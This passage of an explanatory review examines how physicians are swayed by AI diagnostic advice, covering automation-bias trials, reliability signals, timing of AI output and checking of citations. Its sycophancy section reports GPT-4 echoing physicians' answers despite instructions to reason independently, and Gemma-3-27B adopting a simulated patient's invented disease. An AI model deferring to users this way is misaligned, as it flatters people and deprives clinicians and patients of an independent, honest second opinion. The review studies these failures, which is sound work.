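The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence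 for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because the second group also received good advice in three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The others could not be misled by its advice, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger.

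The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced even bigger drops. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the middle group, between the least and most experienced readers described earlier, was 81.3% accurate with right suggestions and 24.8% accurate with wrong ones. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Dratsch's readers saw a suggestion with every image and had to choose one category, whereas Qazi's physicians could ignore the advice and earned partial credit for sound reasoning. Still, performance was worse with wrong advice in both studies, despite the different countries and very different tasks.

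It is less clear how much experience protects clinicians from being misled by AI errors. It only partly protected Dratsch's readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to settle how much experience helps.

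### What a trial without a no-AI group can show

Random assignment in Qazi's trial makes it fairly certain that the planted errors caused the lower scores. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. If they would have scored 65% unaided, even advice that was wrong half the time helped them, but if they would have scored 80%, it harmed them.

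*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include a group without AI. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and the median score was 74% with conventional resources alone and 76% with GPT-4 as well. The 74% is not a reliable baseline for Qazi's trial, which lacked one, because the physicians and cases were different.

Two other studies suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below the baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The group was small, and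 the test set contained far more AI errors than routine screening would. The experiment still bears on the "no referral needed" row of the table, because here too the software's error was failing to raise a concern.

A hospital also can't use Qazi's trial to estimate ChatGPT's overall effect on accuracy, because half of the advice in the treatment group was wrong. If flawed advice lowers accuracy by 28 points per case, a 5% error rate would lower average accuracy by about 1.4 points compared with flawless advice. Whether ChatGPT would still raise accuracy overall depends on how much the other 95% of the advice improves on unaided work, which the trial didn't measure because it had no unaided group. The 1.4-point estimate is also uncertain, because physicians who rarely see errors may be worse at catching them. Flawed advice still lowered the physicians' accuracy after their training course,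 but the trial can't show how much the course helped because everyone had taken it.

### The reply from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made two points in reply to the trial, the first being that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that supports this. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the advice harmed their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent. If this is right, a warning about AI in particular may not address the cause, and a clinician who becomes wary of software may still be misled by a confident colleague.

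Their second point is that the right response depends on how well the physician performs relative to the system. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the system would be right in 18 and only the physician in 8. A physician who reads Qazi's trial and decides to distrust all advice would get those 8 cases right but miss the 18. If the system were right in only 70% of cases, the figures would be 14 and 24, and distrusting all advice would lead to more correct decisions than following it.

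Physicians may already trust their own answers too much. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled studies of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including heart tracings, knee scans and endoscopy. Participants answered first, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was about 80% accurate in most of the studies. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice was a bigger problem than following wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and Salz (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct this, it is usually better to give a case to either the human or the AI alone.

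Some physicians argue, in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay described by Medical Economics, that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two working together. Goh's trial fits that view, since GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, but it was a single trial with only six cases.

The reply is a persuasive argument against general suspicion as a remedy. It is less useful to a physician with one patient, who needs to know who is more likely to be right about that patient, which an average over all cases doesn't show. A way to recognize the 8 cases without giving up the 18 would help most.

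### Telling people how reliable the advice is

Some systems display a number or color to show how reliable a recommendation is. (Citations also act as a cue to trust, but they raise separate problems.) A useful signal leads people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. If a study reports only that people rejected more wrong advice, the signal may simply have made them distrust all advice.

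Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several signals in an experiment with 272 US adults from an online panel. They were not clinicians, and the task was to judge from a person's age, job, education and so on whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people. One group worked alone. The other four saw the prediction of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and three of those also saw something about its reliability:

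- a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time
- the AI's confidence in each prediction
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, alongside the overall 80%

The researchers produced the last figure by training a second model to find where the first one tended to go wrong. The second model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right for the person's group. A hospital version might show "right for 62% of past patients over 80 with kidney disease".

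The two case-level signals should be low when the AI is wrong. The researchers chose the AI's wrong predictions so that both signals were low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. The table gives each group's score and compares its odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only the prediction. Odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so if people follow correct advice 80% of the time, doubling the odds raises that to 89%.

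| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, signals low | Odds of following wrong advice, signals high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

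Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people somewhat more willing to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, though the two increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. Their scores were not significantly better than those of people working alone. Both case-level signals improved scores by about 4 points and increased acceptance of right advice. They also helped people reject wrong advice when the signal was low, but when it was misleadingly high, people followed wrong advice more often than if they had seen no signal.

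*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and four colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for physicians from this experiment and says that the figure for similar past cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results don't support that well. People who saw the figure followed confident but wrong advice less often than people who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups followed it more often than people who saw neither. The safer conclusion for a hospital is that a figure for similar patients is more informative than one overall figure, but that this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it to a well-tested confidence score.

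Confidence labels are much more useful when they reflect whether the advice is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, half of which was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the labels matched it (high when right, low when wrong), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

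Fregosi and colleagues also found that, among people whose first answer was wrong, most accepted correct advice when it was labeled high-confidence, but most rejected it when it was labeled low-confidence. This should concern hospitals, because a system that labels too much of its correct advice as low-confidence will lead clinicians to ignore that advice.

### A traffic light for physicians

Neither of those experiments involved clinicians, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a similar idea on physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two added cues. As before, physicians were given six cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors.

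The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic-light rating of the particular recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, three LLMs each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software takes the mean. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 85% and 75%, the mean would be 85% and the light would be red.

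Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be anywhere from slight to about as large as the whole loss in the first trial, which used a different version of ChatGPT. Because the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, a hospital can't tell from them whether physicians who saw the cues also rejected more correct advice. If they did, the resulting loss was smaller than the gain on the flawed cases.

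It is also unclear which cue caused the effect. The income experiment suggests it was the traffic light, because overall accuracy alone had little effect there, but physicians may respond differently. A bigger concern is that researchers planted the errors. Other LLMs may easily spot a mistake inserted into a good answer but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, particularly as one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. The light would then be green or orange when the physician most needed a warning. Before buying such a tool, a hospital should test it on errors that its own AI system has made.

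### Asking physicians to judge reliability unaided

A simpler option is to ask clinicians whether the advice seems reliable, without giving them a signal. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians, mostly early in their careers, from one Japanese hospital department. The physicians read 20 case histories from AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was on the list in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own, and ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the AI's list included the right one.

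The question did not help. Those ten physicians included the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, against 46% for the other ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers to the question suggest why:

| | Physician thought the right diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| **It was on the list** | 87 | 13 |
| **It was not on the list** | 64 | 36 |

The physicians mostly said yes whether the list was good or bad, and they recognized only 36 of the 100 bad lists. The study did not record a diagnosis before the physicians saw the list, so it can't show whether the question made anyone abandon correct advice. But they wrongly rejected good lists 13 times in 100, which suggests that excessive doubt was not the main problem.

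Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the AI's list correctly and 20.8% when they had not, and they suggest that better judgments of the AI could improve diagnosis. The effect could just as well run the other way, since a physician who already knows that the patient has shingles can see at once whether shingles is on the list. With only 20 physicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit from asking them to judge the list, and the researchers estimate that a follow-up would need about 158. But finding no benefit makes sense, because the question gave the physicians no new information and took up some of their three minutes.

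### Fitting a signal into the rule

A reliability signal changes only the first of the four factors, the chance of error. Suppose the invented clinic adds a traffic-light signal. If a green light on a "no referral needed" recommendation lowers the chance of error from 15% to 5%, a minute spent checking it is still worth about 0.27, more than a minute on an ordinary dose change. A red light on the timing of a blood test might raise the chance of error from 4% to 20%, but a minute spent checking it would be worth only 0.04, less than a minute on an ordinary renewal.

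The doctor should therefore use the light mainly to choose among recommendations of the same kind, such as which of the six doses to check first and which to send to the pharmacist. If the doctor went by color alone, they would check the blood tests marked red and approve the referral decisions marked green without reading them.

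## Forming a view before or after seeing the output

Clinicians can form their own assessment before looking at an AI system's recommendation, or read the recommendation first and then decide. The way software displays its output often determines which comes first. For example, a doctor who opens a recommendation marked "no referral needed" has read the system's answer before thinking about the patient. Clinicians can often change this order by writing down their own assessment before looking at the system's. Some tools run during the consultation and offer suggestions while the patient is still talking.

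### The case for committing first

The main reason for clinicians to form a view before seeing the AI's output is anchoring, in which an early answer pulls later judgments toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts' AI-assisted estimates were, on average, about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's. This happened whether the AI's estimate was better or worse than theirs, and the effect grew under time pressure. Anchoring can also make clinicians look less carefully. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes ophthalmologists who spent less time on images that software had labeled green, even though they knew the software checked for only a limited number of signs.

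A written first answer also gives the clinician something to compare with the system's output. If a doctor writes "probably gout, but rule out an infected joint" and then reads "gout" in the output, they can see that the system left out the infection. They might never have thought of it if they had read the output first.

Patients may also prefer doctors to form their own view first. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine eye consultations. Participants trusted decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the images, but this gap disappeared if the doctor had assessed them before seeing the AI's output.

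Forming a view before seeing the AI's output takes extra time, though trials have found the increase to be small. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be because checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who checks properly has to do that reasoning whether it comes before or after seeing the output.

### First answers are hard to give up

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output has a less obvious drawback, because clinicians also anchor on their own answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the output. The table gives their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the correct answer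 is most certain.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's output helped radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the radiologists' behavior makes them plausible. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, including about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. Since the AI was right about 94% of all findings, keeping their first answers probably lost them more correct answers than it saved. Answering first did not make them slower.

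Other research gives some support to seeing the output early. A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies found that clinicians gained more from AI when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when the two came one after the other (summarized in Qian, 2026, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*).

Doctors think of a few explanations within seconds of meeting a patient, which then steer the questions they ask. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions and diagnosed 69% of cases correctly, compared with 63% for a group with no list. A third group saw a list only after giving a provisional diagnosis and reached 65%, a gain over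 the no-list group that could be due to chance. The early lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order and always included the right one. The trial therefore supports reminding doctors early what to consider, but it didn't test what happens when a system offers a single wrong answer.

### A trial of both orders with an LLM

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) describes a randomized trial of 70 US physicians that compared forming a view before seeing the AI's output with forming one afterward. Thirty-nine were still in specialist training, 31 had finished it, and nearly all practiced internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers had customized GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and criticize both.

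In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system at the start and could use it throughout. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and decided whether to revise. Graders who did not know the group assignments scored each case out of 19 points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

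| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both AI groups scored significantly higher than physicians with ordinary resources. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, whereas assisted physicians in Goh's earlier trial scored well below the AI alone. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% score for ordinary resources comes from the AI-second group's first answers. That group's 7-point gain compares its answers before and after using AI, and some of it may have come from looking at the case a second time.

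The 3-percentage-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of AI second to 7.6 in favor of AI first). AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). These parts matter most to a patient, but they account for only 4 of the 19 points per case, so the advantage is about a third of a point. Because this was one of several secondary results, another trial should repeat it before a hospital relies on it.

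AI-second physicians took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though this difference could also be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds. AI-second physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than Fogliato's radiologists. After the physicians saw the system's response, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

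The trial's design favored showing physicians the AI's output first in one respect. The system was highly accurate and the researchers inserted no deliberate errors, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. Forming a view first helps most when the advice is wrong, which was rare in this trial.

### When the system anchors on the clinician

The AI-second group had another disadvantage, which the researchers noticed only when they read the transcripts. They had given the system standing instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not seem to be doing so.

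To test this, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the system's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed unaided. This happened in 3% of cases when the system had not seen any physician's answers and in 48% when physicians had pasted theirs in. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The analysis was small and unplanned, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss. It means that the second opinion was not independent. It does not show that the system's advice got worse, since a physician's idea may be a good one that the system would otherwise have missed.

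This matters because agreement is reassuring only if the two opinions are formed separately. In the earlier example, the physician is right in 80 of 100 cases and the system in 90. Suppose they never give the same wrong answer. They agree in 72 cases, and the shared answer is always right. In the 18 cases where only the system is right, its disagreement gives the physician a useful warning. Now suppose the system is shown the physician's answer and repeats it half the time. They agree in 86 cases but are wrong in 10 of them, and the useful warnings drop from 18 to 9.

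Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Everett and colleagues suggest that it comes from a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a simulated patient believed they had "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented. Within one exchange, Gemma-3-27B moved the invented disease to the top of its list of diagnoses, replacing the correct one. Everett's trial used GPT-4. Neither model is among today's strongest, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current products.

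### Asking without giving the answer away

The remedy is to ask for the second opinion without revealing the first:

1. Write down the likeliest diagnoses, the next step, and how sure you are.
2. Open a new conversation and enter the patient's findings without your opinion.
3. Compare the two answers and look into the differences.
4. Only then show the system your answer, if you want it criticized.

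A clinician can reveal an opinion to the tool without stating it. Asking "Could this be a clot in the lung?" reveals one, and if the tool reads the patient's record, a scan request or a colleague's provisional diagnosis may do the same. The choice of findings can also reveal an opinion. Kostopoulou and colleagues warn that what a doctor enters may already reflect the diagnosis the doctor has in mind, so it is worth including the findings that don't fit.

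*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) distinguishes between a model that accepts a false claim in the user's first question and one that answers correctly but changes its answer when the user challenges it. If a system drops its diagnosis after a doctor objects, the doctor should ask which finding changed the answer. If no finding did, the change is not evidence that the doctor was right.

A trial in kidney medicine came close to testing this sequence. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex cases to 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists. The 53 physicians in the AI group answered first and then saw a GPT-5 suggestion that was the same whatever they had written. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 25.4% of answers before they saw the suggestion and 57.5% after. The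 group without AI reached 37.2%.

Physicians abandoned only 1 of 69 correct first answers after seeing a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. This is not an RSR, because the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the physician, who then had no wrong suggestion to resist. Physicians did less well when they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, correcting 85 of 178 answers, a RAIR of 48%.

Oddly, the AI group's first answers were much worse than those of the group without AI, possibly because physicians who knew a suggestion was coming put less work into their own answers. The two groups took a similar amount of time even though the AI group had an extra step, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A careless first answer would offer little protection against anchoring and would be of little use for comparison with the AI's suggestion.

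### Advice during the consultation

A live AI assistant makes it hard for doctors to form their own view first, because its suggestions appear while they are still deciding what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with LLM-simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions and examinations. In the other 120, the doctors had no assistant and could not look anything up. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

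Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was right in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, where doctors can usually consult a guideline or a colleague.

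The study also looked for over-reliance. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Some of these doctors may have made the same mistake independently, especially in hard cases. To compare, the researchers ran the assistant in the other consultations without showing doctors its output, and the doctors' first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestions in 19 of 47 (40%). After adjustment, the figures were 55.8% and 38.8%. This 17-point gap is a better estimate than the 57% of how often seeing a wrong suggestion led the doctor to adopt it, but it is very uncertain (from −2.7 to 36.8 points) and could be due to chance.

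The assistant's effect seemed to depend on how hard the case was. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artifact, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how often unassisted doctors got them right, with only about three unassisted consultations per case. If all three doctors happened to succeed, the case counted as easy, and assisted doctors could only match them or do worse.

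### Routine and difficult cases

For a routine case in the clinician's own field, the evidence modestly favors forming a view first. The clinician is likely to be right, so the AI has few errors to correct, and a wrong suggestion can do more harm than a right one does good. One line in the notes, such as "tension headache, no scan", is enough to record the view. The clinician can then read the system's answer for anything they missed. The worst approach is to read the system's answer first and assume it has been checked because no objection came to mind immediately.

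For a difficult case, or one outside the clinician's field, there is better evidence for consulting the system early. Kostopoulou's early lists, Everett's results for diagnosis and next steps, and the live assistant's gains in hard cases all support this. It is safer to ask for a broad list of possibilities than for a single answer, and to ask while there is still time to question and examine the patient again. The clinician can still write down a first impression beforehand, which takes under a minute and keeps a record of their own thinking, though no trial described here tested that combination.

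Forming a view first also helps clinicians decide how much weight to give the AI's advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes research by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which AI helped radiologists most when they were unsure and it was confident, while advice the AI was unsure about worsened their performance. Rajpurkar proposed showing clinicians AI advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians can apply that rule themselves only if they judge how sure they are before seeing the advice.

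## Checking the sources and explanations offered

AI systems usually give reasons for their recommendations, such as links to guidelines, a highlighted area on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning. When a recommendation differs from the answer a clinician has already written down, these reasons can expose a mistake in either one. They can also persuade the clinician to give up a right answer, so the clinician needs to check them too. *Where Evidence-Based Medicine Meets AI* advises physicians to prefer tools that cite sources and then to evaluate those sources, which takes most of the effort.

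### Steps for a cited recommendation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. In practice this comes to six steps:

1. Open the source and confirm that it is the document the citation names.
2. Find the passage. Searching for the drug name or the number in the claim is usually quickest.
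3. Compare the passage with the claim, word by word if the claim includes a dose or threshold.
4. Compare the source's patients with this one, including their age, other illnesses and country.
5. Check the date, and whether a newer edition has replaced the source.
6. Search briefly for stronger evidence that the answer leaves out, such as a national guideline or a large trial.

Clinicians can easily be too generous at the third step by filling gaps in a passage with what they already know. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a stricter rule, written for an LLM that judges evidence. The evidence has to state or directly imply the claim, including its numbers, units and qualifiers. If it doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "not supported", even if the LLM would otherwise judge the claim true.

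The fourth step matters most to clinicians who work far from where the research took place. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries gave OpenEvidence common cases and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. But the references came overwhelmingly from the United States, and the tool left malaria out of the possible diagnoses for a feverish child in Kenya. The study was small, and the tool may have improved since mid-2025, when the study was done.

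Few clinicians have time to apply all six steps to every cited claim in a plan, so they should check the riskiest claims first, such as those about doses.

### A real source that does not support the advice

The 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, diabetes and reduced kidney function needs a blood thinner. Suppose the drafted plan recommends apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day, half the usual dose, "because of reduced kidney function", and cites the drug's US prescribing information. She weighs 70 kg, and her blood creatinine, which rises as kidney function falls, is 1.6 mg/dL.

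The document exists and covers the right drug and condition. Its passage on the lower dose mentions creatinine. A hurried reader might check no further and approve the plan.

The cited passage recommends 2.5 mg for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets only the creatinine criterion, so the passage supports the usual 5 mg dose. The lower dose could leave her with too little protection against a stroke.

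The error is easy to miss because many drugs do need a lower dose when the kidneys are weak. Her stomach bleed in the spring doesn't make the citation valid either, because it isn't one of the three criteria, though it may be a reason to reconsider blood thinners altogether. A doctor in Europe would also have to check the European prescribing information, which has an additional rule for severely reduced kidney function.

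### How well current tools cite

Early chatbots often invented references, but specialized clinical tools now seem to do so rarely. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. General chatbots may be less reliable. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49% of the citations in its orthopedic answers were correct in every bibliographic detail, although this strict count treated small typing errors the same as serious errors.

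*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricating citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. In another study, Paije Wilson and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments and found inaccuracies in how it summarized its sources, according to *Article of Interest* (2026) from WHSLA, a Wisconsin library association.

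Physicians' opinions of a tool's sources are a weak substitute for this kind of check. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general LLMs. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points, and physicians also rated its answers easier to verify. In the main analysis, however, physicians saw the answers without their citations. The results were similar among those who did see citations, but the median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to open the sources. Physicians agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which answer was easier to verify. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. Spichak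 (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence paid those who did.

Such ratings can miss discrepancies like one in the same study. Two AI systems answered a question about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, and both attributed their schedules to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. One schedule had tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and yearly after that. The other had tests every three to six months in the first year and yearly after that. A reader would have to open the society's guidance to find out which schedule is right for the second year.

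In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 LLMs 222 questions based on four heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and another LLM judged whether it supported the whole claim. The best models passed both checks for 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%.

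The claims outside that 37% were not necessarily wrong. When the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found full support for 85% of its claims. The model had often quoted only part of what it relied on. If a quotation covers half of a claim, the surrounding paragraphs may support the rest, so it is worth reading them before rejecting the claim. It is also worth searching for the quotation itself, since 31% of the quotations from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed the check against the guideline.

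Even when a high proportion of individual claims are supported, many answers contain at least one that isn't. If each claim in a 12-claim plan independently has a 95% chance of full support, all 12 are fully supported in only 54% of plans (0.95¹²). This helps explain why SourceCheckup, an earlier audit that Zhang and colleagues summarize, found that half or more of LLM answers to medical questions lacked full support. An answer fails SourceCheckup's scoring if it contains even one unsupported statement, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

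A bad citation can also accompany a true claim. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check the answers of two older models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant to the question. Yet 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements were factually correct when they cited an irrelevant passage, compared with 97.1% when they cited a relevant one. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-8B, at 85.3% and 94.0%. When a citation fails the check, the claim is unproven, and the clinician needs to look for a better source before deciding that the claim is false.

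### How citations changed physicians' decisions

In the CORA study, where physicians corrected 110 errors and introduced 23, Chanda and colleagues also tested what citations do to a physician's judgment.

Between the first and final answers, each physician read the passages CORA had cited and rated whether each contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The instructions, repeated above every rating, were to judge this separately from whether the answer seemed correct. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that well-known titles would not influence the ratings.

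The table covers the decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right:** physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **CORA wrong:** physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to switch to CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Of the 23 errors they introduced, 15 came from switching from a right answer to a wrong one that seemed to have support, and two came from switching to a wrong one that didn't. CORA was right in the other six cases, so its advice can't explain those errors.

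It was still reasonable to give weight to a supporting citation. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the citations and the researchers took the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one citation seemed supportive and 65.8% of those where none did. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporting citation** | 143 | 11 | 154 |
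| **No supporting citation** | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| **Total** | 168 | 24 | 192 |

CORA gave 168 right answers and 24 wrong ones, a ratio of 7 to 1. The ratio was 13 to 1 among answers with a citation that most raters judged supportive, and about 2 to 1 among the rest. A physician who ignored citations would therefore lose useful information. But 11 of the 24 wrong answers had a supportive citation, so checking for support alone would miss them.

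Chanda and colleagues think the trouble comes from passages that cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer correctly. A useful test is to reread the passage and see whether it also fits one's own answer. For example, a paragraph that says rosacea causes facial redness fits two subtypes of rosacea equally well, so it gives no reason to switch from one to the other.

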